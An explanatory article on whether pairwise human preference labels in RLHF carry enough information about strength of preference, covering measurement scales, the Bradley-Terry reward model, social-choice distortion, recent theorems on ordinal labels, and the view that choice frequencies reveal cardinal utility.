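# Ordinal and cardinal preference information in AI alignment

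## What a pairwise choice records and what it leaves out

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for fitting a language model's behaviour to what people want. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these picks to train a reward model, a second model that scores any response. The language model then learns to write responses that score highly. Developers ask for picks because they are easy to give. Most people can say which of two poems they like better, though few could write a good one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) add in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that people often find it far easier to state a preference than to assign calibrated scores.

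A pairwise choice records which option a person prefers, but not how strongly. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. These choices don't show which of the two preferences is stronger. They provide only ordinal information, which is information about the order of the options. Cardinal information is about the relative size of the differences in utility, where utility is a number representing how good a response is for a person. A person's strength of preference between two options is the size of the difference in their utility for that person.

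### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether human sensation can be measured, and ended in disagreement. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) proposed to resolve the dispute by classifying scales according to how their numbers can be changed without losing the information they carry.

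An ordinal scale allows any change to its numbers that keeps their order. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals. If talc is 1 and diamond is 10, changing diamond's number to 1,000 loses no information.

An interval scale is stricter. The only change it allows is to multiply all the numbers by a positive constant and add another constant (x′ = ax + c). Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is one such change, with a = 1.8 and c = 32. These changes preserve the ratios between differences, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is half the step from 20 to 40 on either scale. But 20 degrees Celsius is not "twice as hot" as 10, since the same temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit.

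On a ratio scale, such as length, zero means none of the quantity, so it makes sense to say that one object is twice as long as another. The values can be rescaled only by multiplying them all by a positive constant.

Cardinal information about utility is on an interval scale, so once someone picks a zero and a unit, every other number is fixed. Narens (1981), who defines the three scale types in the same way, points out that assuming a scale type also means making an empirical assumption about the thing measured. Anyone who puts utilities on an interval scale is therefore making a claim about people that could be false.

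The scale type matters most when someone takes an average. The middle item of an ordinal list stays in the middle under any order-preserving change to the scores, but the mean can move anywhere between the extremes. Psychologists routinely averaged ordinal scores, often with fruitful results, and Stevens saw no good purpose in outlawing this. He did advise caution, because these averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

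### One ranking, two answers

Suppose one person assigns three responses to a prompt utilities of 0, 1 and 10, and a second person assigns them 0, 9 and 10. Both rank the responses in the same order, so if they always pick the response they like better, they give identical answers to every pairwise question about the three.

The two people should choose differently between the middle response and a coin flip between the worst and best responses. The coin flip has an expected utility of 5 for both. The first person should take it, since the middle response has a utility of only 1 for them, and the second should refuse it, since the middle response has a utility of 9 for them. No number of error-free comparisons among the three responses would tell the two people apart.

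Questions about gambles can measure the strength of preference that a pairwise choice leaves out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the classic method, due to Frank Ramsey and later to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The questioner varies the odds of a gamble between the best and worst of three responses until the person no longer cares whether she gets the gamble or the middle response. Suppose two people rank the responses the same way, but one reaches that point at a 10% chance of the best response and the other at 90%. On a scale from worst to best, the middle response is then 10% of the way up for the first person and 90% for the second. The method assumes that people value gambles by their expected utility.

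Gambles are relevant to chatbots because a language model draws its response at random from a distribution. A model that answers brilliantly half the time and badly the other half is a coin flip between the two. Kaufmann and colleagues make a similar point about an AI system that must choose between a safe, mediocre action and one that usually goes well but occasionally ends in catastrophe.

With one person, one prompt and a free choice of response, a ranking is enough, because the developer should have the model give the top-ranked response every time. Strength of preference matters when the developer can't do this because people disagree, because improving the response to one prompt makes the response to another worse, or because training has to keep the model near its starting point. All three happen in practice, at different stages of the pipeline.

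### The pipeline in five stages

The stages are label collection, reward modelling, aggregation over people and prompts, policy optimisation, and evaluation.

Annotators are given prompts and pairs of responses, preferably sampled from the model being trained or a closely related one. They can often report how strongly they prefer one response. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale without a tie from Anthropic's early work on its Claude models. Pairwise labels that include a degree of preference are called graded comparisons. Anthropic reduced its eight points to a binary signal before training the reward model, and Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course based on the book that almost everyone does this. Ratings of single responses, say from 1 to 5,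 are mostly kept only as metadata. The resulting dataset is therefore a list of triples, each made up of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Lambert notes that both responses may be wrong, so the label lacks a zero point as well as a unit.

Reward modelling takes in the triples and hands on a function r(x, y), one number for each response y to a prompt x. In the usual design, which Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, sets out step by step, developers add a small layer to a language model so that it outputs a single score. To fit the scores they need some assumption about how scores produce choices, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

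P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 point gives a 73% chance of winning, a lead of 2 points 88%, and a lead of 5 points more than 99%. When the formula describes a person with utilities u, the difference is multiplied by her choice sharpness b, so she picks y over y′ with probability σ(b(u(y) − u(y′))). She nearly always picks what is better for her when b is high, and chooses almost at random when b is low.

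The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator actually made, summed over the dataset, with y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one:

Loss = −Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

The loss on a triple is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below. Training raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's, but more weakly the further ahead the chosen response already is. If annotators split evenly over a pair, their choices have opposite effects, which balance when the two scores are equal.

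Only differences enter the formula, so one can add a constant to all the scores for a prompt and change nothing. Pukdee and colleagues also work out what the fit produces when the assumption is wrong. Comparison data encode, for each prompt and pair, a probability that one response wins. If no set of scores reproduces those probabilities, training on enough data settles on the Bradley-Terry model closest to them, with more weight on the pairs that the dataset compares more often. (Closeness here is Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.)

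The labels don't record how strongly people prefer one response to another, yet the reward model's scores differ by specific amounts. Those amounts can only come from how often people choose each response and from the assumed logistic curve.

Developers seldom aggregate annotators' preferences in a separate step. They put all the labels into the same loss and get one score per response. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns against treating this score as a neutral "human preference", because it also depends on the sampling scheme, the label model and the loss. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) use the term "mythical user" for the person whose utilities would best explain everyone's pooled choices. Some developers discard even more information. According to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*,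 many prominent deployments first reduce the labels on each pair to a majority vote, which makes a 51–49 split look the same as a unanimous verdict.

Training also pools comparisons across prompts. Annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, but training has to trade off response quality on one prompt against quality on another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, imagine a model that wins on two of three prompts by polishing style, while its rival wins on the third by removing a dangerous medical error. Counting wins favours the model with the better style.

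Policy optimisation takes in the scores and a starting model. It hands on a policy π, the trained language model seen as a rule that gives each prompt a distribution over responses. In one line, training looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_start).

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second penalises drift from the starting model, and λ, the KL penalty weight, sets how heavily. Ordinal scales do not support averaging scores. In the idealised solution that Halpern and colleagues give, training multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/λ) and rescales so that the total is 1. If the starting model produces the three responses from the gamble equally often and λ is 5, then with scores of 0, 1 and 10 the trained model gives the middle response about 13% of the time. With scores of 0, 9 and 10, which rank the responses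 in the same order, the figure is about 42%.

Some methods skip the separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the policy directly on the triples. The policy's probabilities still implicitly encode the same Bradley-Terry scores, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that DPO inherits the aggregation problem too.

Developers very often evaluate finished models by win rate. On the public site Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), users see two models' responses side by side and vote for one or declare a tie. Lambert reports that Arena reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026. Gölz and colleagues observe that the site's leaderboard fits a single Bradley-Terry model to votes from users with different tastes and tasks. Developers thus commonly train and test models on the same kind of record, so whatever a pairwise choice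 omits is missing from both training and evaluation.

### Choosing for a group

When people disagree, "the best response" can mean several things. Suppose five people rank responses A, B and C. Three rank them A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. Given two responses, each person always picks the one they rank higher.

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. Here it is A, which wins 3–2 against both B and C. Some sets of rankings have no Condorcet winner. If three people have the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle.

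The Borda score of an option is the share of comparisons it wins against randomly drawn alternatives. In the five-person case, B has the highest score, 0.7, because it is nobody's last choice. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda rule favors broadly acceptable options over those backed by a narrower majority. They also show that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda score, given unlimited data and no limit on what the reward model can express.

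The rankings do not determine an option's average utility, which is the mean of everyone's utilities for it. Suppose the three people in the majority have utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0 for A, B and C, and the other two have 0, 1 and 0.5. The rankings would be the same if the majority instead had 1, 0.1 and 0, and the other two had 0, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Response | Majority contests won | Borda score | Average utility, first case | Average utility, second case |
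|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 1 | 0.7 | 0.94 | 0.14 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

A method that picks B does as well as possible in the first case. In the second, it achieves an average of 0.14, and the best possible average, 0.60, is 4.3 times as high. Distortion is the largest such ratio across all the populations the method might face. Gölz and colleagues applied this concept from voting theory to alignment. They assume that people choose probabilistically, following the Bradley-Terry model, so their bounds on distortion depend on b.

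Calculating distortion requires more information than an interval scale for each person provides. Adding 10 to every utility in the second case lowers the ratio from 4.3 to about 1.05. Gölz and colleagues avoid this by restricting all utilities to the range from 0 to 1, and they treat the numbers as comparable between people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gambles alone do not justify such comparisons. Two people may rank three holidays the same way and accept all the same gambles, even though the holidays range from living hell to a dream come true for one and from bad to quite bad for the other.

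### Three views

Whitfill and Slocum argue that developers must collect preference strength directly, for instance by asking annotators how much money an improvement is worth to them. A second view is that choices already reveal strength, because people choose less consistently when two options are close in value, and a model such as Bradley-Terry can use that inconsistency to estimate how far apart the options are. A third view is that developers should choose objectives that don't require preference strength, such as Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which trains a policy that no other policy beats in pairwise preference.

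Views differ on whether the consistency of a choice measures how much the choice matters or only how easy the difference is to see. They also differ on whether people can report strength of preference reliably enough to be worth asking, whether average utility is the right target when people disagree, and how much average utility a method that uses only the order of preferences must lose. The remaining questions are whether reward models and policies improve in practice when labels include strength of preference, and whether an evaluation that counts wins could detect the improvement.

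## The view that strength of preference must be collected directly

Whitfill and Slocum base their case for collecting strength of preference on a difference between two tasks. An annotator compares two responses to one prompt, while a developer has to choose between whole models, each of which will usually be better than the other on some prompts.

In their example, model A gives sound medical advice on one prompt where model B makes an error, and B has better style on two other prompts. They value the medical correction at 100 and each stylistic improvement at 0.2, so A is better overall by 99.6, although B wins on more prompts.

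Whitfill and Slocum's example involves only one person's preferences, the developer's own view of which model is best. The difficulty would therefore remain even if every annotator gave the same answer to every pairwise question.

### Two developers with identical data

Their theorem concerns any algorithm that takes a set of ordinal comparisons and a set of available models and returns one of the models. No such algorithm can return the best available model for every possible developer and every possible set of models, however many comparisons it has.

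The proof needs only two models, A and B, and two prompts, the medical prompt and one of the style prompts. Suppose one developer runs a symptom checker and values the medical correction at 100 and the better spelling at 0.2. Another runs a copy-editing service whose customers paste in medical text to have the commas fixed, and her values are reversed. Both developers think A gives the better medical answer and B has the better spelling, so they label every pair the same way and produce identical datasets. An algorithm given the same data and the same options must return the same model to both developers, and that model will be the wrong choice for one of them.

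Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the two developers would agree on those as well. Tossing a coin doesn't help either, because it gives each developer the wrong model half the time.

This worst-case result shows that every algorithm fails some developer, but not how many developers it fails or how badly. To show that trade-offs between prompts arise in training, Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out pairs through a DPO training run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the pairs ended with a higher loss than they started with.

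That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. DPO measures the policy against a frozen copy of its starting model, so every pair starts with a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. A pair ends above that level only if training has shifted the policy towards the rejected response relative to the chosen one, which happened on 27% of pairs. Some of these shifts may result from a trade-off. Others may be on pairs where most people would have preferred the rejected response, and a good model ought to have a high loss on those.

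### One unit for all prompts

How much information would be enough? Whitfill and Slocum answer with a result from decision theory. They treat a prompt as a state of the world that may or may not come about, a response as an outcome, and a model as a plan that fixes what happens in each state. Choosing a model is then like choosing a bet. Suppose the developer can compare any two models, her preferences are transitive and continuous, and mixing two models with the same third model never reverses her preference between them. Then she ranks models as if by adding up

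U(π) = Σₓ Σᵧ π(y | x) · r(x, y)

for some reward function r. Their uniqueness theorem states how far her preferences pin r down. Two reward functions r and r′ rank all models the same way if and only if

r′(x, y) = a · r(x, y) + c(x), with a > 0.

The shift c can differ from prompt to prompt, but the multiplier a must be the same for every prompt. Every model has to answer the medical prompt, so adding 50 to the score of every response to it raises every model's total by 50 and changes no choice between models. Multiplying the scores on the two style prompts by 1,000 also preserves the developer's preferences within each prompt, but each stylistic improvement is then worth 200, and B beats A by 300.

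In Stevens's terms, each prompt has its own interval scale with its own zero, and all the scales must share one unit.

Whitfill and Slocum define preferences on a single prompt over distributions of responses, so the two developers in the proof also agree about gambles. This makes the theorem stronger than a plain contrast between ordinal and cardinal data would suggest. One could ask both developers Ramsey's questions one prompt at a time, place every response exactly on the scale from worst to best, and still be unable to tell them apart. Telling them apart requires a way to compare strength of preference across prompts. A label such as "much better" provides this only if annotators mean the same thing by it on a question about drug doses and on a request for a limerick.

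The exchange rate r includes how often users send a prompt, because the formula for U has no separate term for frequency. A developer can get the frequency from her logs, but logs don't record the other part of r, which is how much is at stake each time.

Whitfill and Slocum measure strength of preference in dollars, using annotators' willingness to pay (WTP) for the better response, on the grounds that a dollar is the same size on every prompt. They reject a basic Likert rating because a 5 doesn't represent five times the value of a 1. They prove that if a developer had accurate WTP answers for every pair of responses, they could fit a reward model to the dollar differences, maximise its average, and always end up with the best available model. The proof assumes that an extra dollar always adds the same amount of utility.

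But simple choices can also supply the unit. One could ask the first developer whether she would rather correct the medical error or fix one spelling mistake, then ten, then a thousand. She should switch at around 500, which gives the exchange rate, just as the odds at which someone accepts a gamble locate the middle response. So the theorem rules out comparisons between responses to the same prompt, which is what developers collect, but not ordinal questions about bundles of improvements. Whitfill and Slocum use such a question in one experiment, where labellers compare two models that differ on only three prompts. They don't expect this method to scale, since a labeller might need weeks to decide between GPT-4o and Grok 3.

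Comparing responses to two different prompts is cheaper, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports that it substantially improved reward models trained on a simulated annotator's labels. But it doesn't quite provide the information needed to choose a model. Because c(x) is arbitrary, that choice depends on which prompt has the bigger improvement between responses, rather than on whether a good answer to one prompt is "better" than a good answer to another.

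### Prompts as voters

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, reach a similar conclusion through voting theory and add a bound on how much utility a developer can lose. They treat prompts as the voters, whereas work that compares alignment to an election usually gives that role to annotators, as Gölz and colleagues do. The candidates are the strategies a model learned in pretraining ("circuits" in the paper), such as answering directly or working slowly and checking each step. A prompt's ballot ranks the strategies by how good a response each would give to it.

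In Zhao and colleagues' model, post-training creates no new strategies and only changes which strategy each prompt is assigned to. The language model turns each prompt into an internal representation and treats all prompts with the same representation alike. There are far more possible prompts than representations, so many prompts share one. They support the assumption of a fixed set of strategies with evidence that reasoning behaviours already exist in pretrained models and that reinforcement learning on a single example can work well. They acknowledge that how post-training works is still debated.

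The labeller in this model is ideal. She can correctly say which of two strategies gives the better response to any prompt, and she can answer any number of these questions.

Their smallest example has three prompts, three strategies and a model so crude that it gives every prompt the same representation. It must therefore pick one strategy for everything. Call the strategies the specialist, the oddball and the all-rounder. These utilities satisfy the example's conditions:

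| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total utility | Comparisons won, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Oddball | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All-rounder | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

The all-rounder is best by a wide margin, but it comes second on every prompt. The specialist has the highest Borda score, so Bradley-Terry training favours the specialist. A majority vote does too, since the specialist beats each rival on two of the three prompts. The all-rounder loses to the specialist by 0.1 on two prompts and beats it by 0.9 on the third, but each result counts as one comparison.

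A different voting rule wouldn't solve this. If the all-rounder's utilities were 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, every ranking would stay the same, but the all-rounder's total would drop to 1.1 and the specialist would become the right choice. A rule that uses only the rankings would choose the same option in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one of them.

Zhao and colleagues say the Borda count fails mainly on compromise candidates like the all-rounder, but Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as a rule that favours compromises. Both can be right, because an option's Borda score depends on the other options. If we add two weak strategies that lose to both the specialist and the all-rounder on the first two prompts and fall between them on the third, the all-rounder now wins 9 of its 12 comparisons and the specialist 8, although neither has changed. Halpern and colleagues also discuss a related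 weakness, in which adding near-copies of a response changes the scores of the others.

### A loss that grows with the number of strategies

In their general theorem, Zhao and colleagues show that for every pretrained model and training algorithm, there are utilities for which the trained model does badly. If the model has m strategies, the average utility of the best model that training could have reached is at least c√m times that of the model the algorithm produces, for some constant c. This ratio is the distortion, here measured over prompts instead of people. Limited capacity alone can't account for the gap, because the best reachable model has the same strategies and the same limits on its representations.

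In a simple example, there are 100 strategies, and the prompts are divided at random into ten groups. Strategy 1 ranks first for prompts in the first group, strategy 2 ranks first for prompts in the second, and so on. Below first place, the strategies are in the same order for every prompt. Because there are so many more prompts than representations, each representation gets a roughly even mix of the ten groups, however training assigns prompts to representations.

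The algorithm receives all the rankings and produces a policy. For any given representation, the policy must give at least one of the ten favourite strategies a probability of no more than a tenth. To make the resulting loss as large as possible, suppose that prompts in the group favouring that strategy get a utility of almost 1 from it and almost 0 from any other. All other prompts get nearly the same utility, about 0.01, from every strategy. These utilities are consistent with the rankings the algorithm received. The trained model averages at most about 0.02, while a model that always used the neglected strategy would average about 0.11, more than five times as much. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, the same construction gives a ratio of about 50.

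The random division also gives a reason to doubt that real objectives look like this. In the hard case, the strategy that suits a prompt is unrelated to the prompt's content. In real prompts, the two are more closely related. For example, two questions about drug doses usually call for the same kind of answer, so a model that represents them alike loses little. The theorem proves that a bad objective exists for every model, but Zhao and colleagues offer only reasoning, not a case from practice, to show that developers run into one.

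### Do annotators suppress backtracking?

Reasoning models often stop in the middle of a solution to doubt a step, check it or start again. Zhao and colleagues call this backtracking, and they think it resembles the all-rounder because it wastes a little time on most problems but rescues a few. When they had another model classify the backtracking of DeepSeek's R1 on ten questions, it labelled the great majority as serving no purpose. They infer that a model learns to check a lot because it can't predict which steps need checking.

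They also corrupted models' reasoning on 25 questions as the models wrote it. Inserting the word "not" every 100 tokens cut an ordinary model's accuracy from 40% to 28%, while the accuracy of a model trained on reasoning traces stayed at 56%. Inserting "\*MEOW\*" instead lowered both models' accuracy by 12 percentage points. These results give mixed support to the idea that reasoning models have learned a more robust strategy.

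In their main study, Zhao and colleagues tested how annotators judge backtracking. They took 50 questions from two benchmarks, MATH and LiveBench (their appendix gives 50 from each), and had Gemini 2.0 Flash answer each question ten times. They discarded the wrong answers and paired correct answers that backtracked with correct answers that didn't. They then asked Gemini 2.0 Pro, acting as the annotator, which answer in each pair it preferred. They gave it either instructions modelled on those OpenAI gave human labellers in 2022 or a short prompt asking for the better response.

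In the original test, the direct answer was the shortest available and the backtracking answer was the longest, so one could object that the annotator just preferred shorter answers. A second version of the test used the shortest answer of each kind.

| Share of pairs in which the annotator preferred the direct answer | LiveBench, full instructions | LiveBench, short prompt | MATH, full instructions | MATH, short prompt |
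|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest direct against longest backtracking | 52% | 70% | 78% | 94% |
| Shortest direct against shortest backtracking | 56% | 70% | 72% | 78% |

Length explains some of the preference on MATH and apparently none on LiveBench. The control is rough, because even the shortest backtracking answer may well be longer than the answer it is compared with. The samples also seem small, since the percentages are consistent with about 27 pairs from LiveBench and 18 or 36 from MATH. On 27 pairs, a score of 56% is a 15 to 12 split, which could easily be chance.

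The bigger problem is the choice of pairs. Backtracking is useful when it turns a wrong answer into a right one, and a study that keeps only correct answers leaves those cases out. This is like testing the all-rounder on the first two prompts and skipping the third. If the annotator had put dollar values on the answers in the same pairs, the direct answers would presumably still have received higher values. So the study shows that one simulated annotator disliked unnecessary backtracking, a result that has nothing to do with the labels being ordinal.

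Ordinal labels could still turn an annotator's mild dislike of a strategy into a bad model. For example, a careful strategy might solve 80 of 100 problems and a direct one 60, all of them among the 80. On the 20 problems that only the careful strategy solves, the annotator picks it. On the other 80, both are right or both are wrong, and she picks the direct answer 70% of the time because it is tidier. The direct strategy then wins 56 comparisons to 44 while solving 20 fewer problems. If she valued a correct answer at 1 and tidiness at 0.1, the careful strategy would have a much higher total value. Ordinal labels count her slight preferences for tidiness the same as her strong preferences for correct answers, so the more numerous slight ones prevail. Zhao and colleagues measured the dislike, but not whether it outweighs correctness in ordinal data.

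Zhao and colleagues suggest an ordinal fix for this case, which is to tell labellers to declare a tie unless one response is significantly better. In the example, that would leave the careful strategy with 20 wins and no losses. They note that this suits only tasks where success is close to all or nothing. A developer could also instruct labellers to reward backtracking, but would then have to know in advance which strategies are good, and the purpose of training is to find that out.

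Human annotators may not share Gemini's preference. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites several studies in which people tended to pick the longer response. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports tests in which three models used as judges favoured padded answers, while Claude slightly disfavoured them. Padding differs from visible doubt, and people might like a thorough answer but dislike one that reverses itself three times. Even so, a preference for length would push human labels towards backtracking, regardless of whether backtracking works.

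A training experiment suggests that much depends on what the annotator sees. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, trained small models to write out their reasoning before replying to everyday requests. The reward model was trained on human preference data and scored only the final reply. These models typically scored 3 to 7 points higher on chat benchmarks than models trained the same way without reasoning. The best of them, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, averaged 44.0, against 35.8 for its counterpart without reasoning. The reasoning also grew longer during training. Ordinary preference labels didn't suppress it here, because only the reply was scored.

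Hiding the reasoning solves the problem only for drawbacks that the reader would otherwise see in the reasoning. Suppose a model asks which other medicines a user takes before it suggests a dose. The question is a small nuisance for most users, but for a few it prevents serious harm. It has to appear in the reply, which annotators will compare with one that suggests a dose right away. The argument of Zhao and colleagues fits this case better than it fits mathematics, where a developer can check the answers and doesn't need preference labels.

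### What both theorems assume

Both theorems require that training can reach only some models. If it could also produce a model with A's medical advice and B's spelling, that model would be best for both the symptom checker and the copy-editing service, and ordinal labels would be enough to find it. Whitfill and Slocum justify the limit on the grounds that a network can represent only some policies and that a KL penalty acts like a cap on how far training can move the model from its starting point. Zhao and colleagues instead limit the number of representations. In the general form of their bound, the guaranteed loss shrinks to a constant when a model has about as many representations as there are prompts.

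A more capable model should therefore face fewer forced trade-offs, to the extent that it can recognise which prompts call for caution. But the KL penalty forces some trade-offs even on a capable model, because its weight λ is the same for all prompts and is measured in the same unit as the rewards. If the reward model scores a medical correction and a spelling fix the same number of points above their alternatives, the penalty limits the policy's change equally on both, even though the developer would accept a larger change on the first.

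The other assumption is that the noise in people's choices carries no information. Both proofs treat a label as a fact about which response is better. Suppose instead that the developers choose by the Bradley-Terry model with b = 1. The developer with the symptom checker would pick the better-spelled response only 55% of the time, and the safe medical advice almost always. For the developer with the copy-editing service, the rates would be reversed. With enough repeated labels, their datasets would no longer match, and the proof would fail.

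Whitfill and Slocum reply that people don't choose like this. Nearly everyone would prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one, and nearly everyone would reject dangerous medical advice, so both frequencies are close to 100%. They add that real datasets typically contain only one comparison for each pair, so there is no frequency to observe. Zhao and colleagues doubt that noise is very informative about strength of preference in reasoning tasks. They also prove that large losses remain possible under a variant of Bradley-Terry in which the odds of a choice depend on the ratio of the utilities instead of their difference.

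## The view that choices already reveal strength, and the assumptions it needs

Someone who lifts two bags of flour to judge which is heavier will almost always be right if one weighs twice as much as the other, but will be close to guessing if they differ by a few grams. If people compare responses in the same way, how often they pick the better one indicates how much better it is. Whitfill and Slocum's proof leaves this information out.

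### From handwriting to log-odds

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone (1927) described people as comparing things, such as two specimens of handwriting, by the impressions they make. The same specimen seems better on some looks than on others, and the person picks whichever one makes the better impression at the time. If two specimens are far apart on average, the weaker one is hardly ever picked, and if they are close, it often is. Thurstone called whatever produces the impression a "discriminal process" and left open whether it was psychical, neural, chemical or electrical.

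His model uses the normal distribution. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the logistic version to Ernst Zermelo, who applied it to chess in 1928, and to Bradley and Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952. In its original form, each option has a positive worth w, and the probability of choosing one option over another is

P = w / (w + w′).

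An option with a worth of 3 beats one with a worth of 1 three times out of four. Writing worth as w = e^(bu), where u is utility and b is choice sharpness, gives the formula in terms of utilities.

Economists reach the same formula through random utility models, in which each option's utility gets a new random term at every choice and the person picks the option with the highest total. If the random terms follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*).

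Working backwards from frequency to strength takes two steps. Let Δ be the difference in utility, so that P = 1 / (1 + e^(−bΔ)). Dividing P by 1 − P gives the odds, which simplify to e^(bΔ). Taking logarithms then gives

Δ = (1/b) · ln(P / (1 − P)).

The logarithm on the right is called the log-odds of the choice. With b = 1, a response that wins 75% of the time is ahead by ln 3, or 1.10. One that wins 90% of the time is ahead by 2.20, and one that wins 99% of the time by 4.60.

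In the Bradley-Terry model, log-odds add along a chain of comparisons, so the odds multiply. If A beats B three times out of four, and B beats C three times out of four, A should beat C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. Hamilton and colleagues credit I. J. Good with showing in 1955 that this multiplication rule leads to the model. Comparing A with C directly tests the model's prediction.

So choice frequencies seem to provide cardinal information without any questions about gambles or money. The economist Gerard Debreu's *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958) is the classic statement of this view. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) list stochastic choice, alongside choice under uncertainty, among the philosopher Patrick Suppes's contributions to cardinal utility, which went against economists' habit of treating utility as ordinal.

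### What learning theory guarantees

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that the standard way of fitting a reward model recovers the true reward weights under certain assumptions. They assume that reward is a weighted sum of d known features of a prompt and response, such as the numbers in a language model's last layer, that the weights are the same for every prompt, and that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model with b set to 1. The error in the fitted weights is then proportional to √(d/n) after n comparisons, so four times as many comparisons halve the error. Because all prompts share the same weights, comparing responses to the same prompt is enough to put rewards for different prompts on a common scale.

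This doesn't guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which always choosing the top-scoring one loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many labels there are. A policy that lowers the scores of responses the data cover poorly avoids the loss.

In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) found that RLHF is not much more difficult for a wide range of preference models. Their method puts an interface between human judges and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that needs numerical rewards. When the algorithm needs the reward for some behaviour, the interface checks whether the reward functions consistent with the answers so far give it roughly the same value. If they don't, people compare the behaviour with a fixed reference many times, and the interface uses the choice curve to convert the share of wins into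 a difference in reward. For example, a 75% share becomes a difference of 1.10. The number of questions people must answer depends on how complex the reward function is, but not on how long the algorithm trains.

Both guarantees weaken where the choice curve is flat, because the number of labels they require grows with the inverse square of the curve's lowest slope. On the logistic curve, the slope is 0.197 at a difference of 1 and 0.0066 at a difference of 5, so raising the largest difference from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of labels required by almost 900.

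Wang and colleagues also prove that the best policy can be impossible to determine in two cases. The first is when the curve is unknown, even if there are only two candidates for it. The second is when people never make mistakes, because on this view a judge who is always right reveals less about strength of preference than one who sometimes makes mistakes.

### The zero and the unit

Choices do not determine where zero falls on each prompt's scale, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves for reward models. This is harmless because the uniqueness theorem in the previous section allows a separate shift for each prompt.

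Comparisons also have to link all the responses, directly or through other responses. If annotators compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the two pairs, their labels don't show how A compares with C. Statisticians represent comparisons as a graph, with options as points and comparisons as lines between them. The graph is connected if you can get from any point to any other along the lines. Fang and colleagues state that if the graph is connected, the choice probabilities determine all the scores once someone has chosen a zero point for them.

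Ordinary preference data never form a connected graph, because annotators don't compare responses to different prompts. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that if annotators compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data give no basis for comparing a poem with a piece of code. But a developer choosing between models only needs to compare the sizes of improvements on different prompts. The Bradley-Terry model allows this without comparisons linking the prompts, provided b is the same on each.

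Choices determine only the product of b and the difference in utility, so b can't be recovered from them. A person with b = 1 picks the better response 90% of the time when its utility is 2.20 higher, and so does a person with b = 2 when its utility is 1.10 higher. Setting b to 1, as Zhu and colleagues do, amounts to choosing a unit. If b never varies, any unit works, because multiplying all scores by the same number doesn't change any choice between models. Doubling the scores has the same effect on training as halving λ, but a developer can compensate by doubling λ.

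### The shape of the curve

Converting a frequency into a difference requires knowing the curve that connects them. The table compares the logistic curve with Thurstone's normal curve, using as its unit the difference at which one option is chosen 75% of the time. The last column gives the number of repeated labels needed to estimate the log-odds with a standard error of 0.5.

| Choice frequency | Log-odds | Relative difference, logistic curve | Relative difference, normal curve | Repeats needed |
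|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 21 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 44 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 4.2 | 3.4 | about 400 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 6.3 | 4.6 | about 4,000 |

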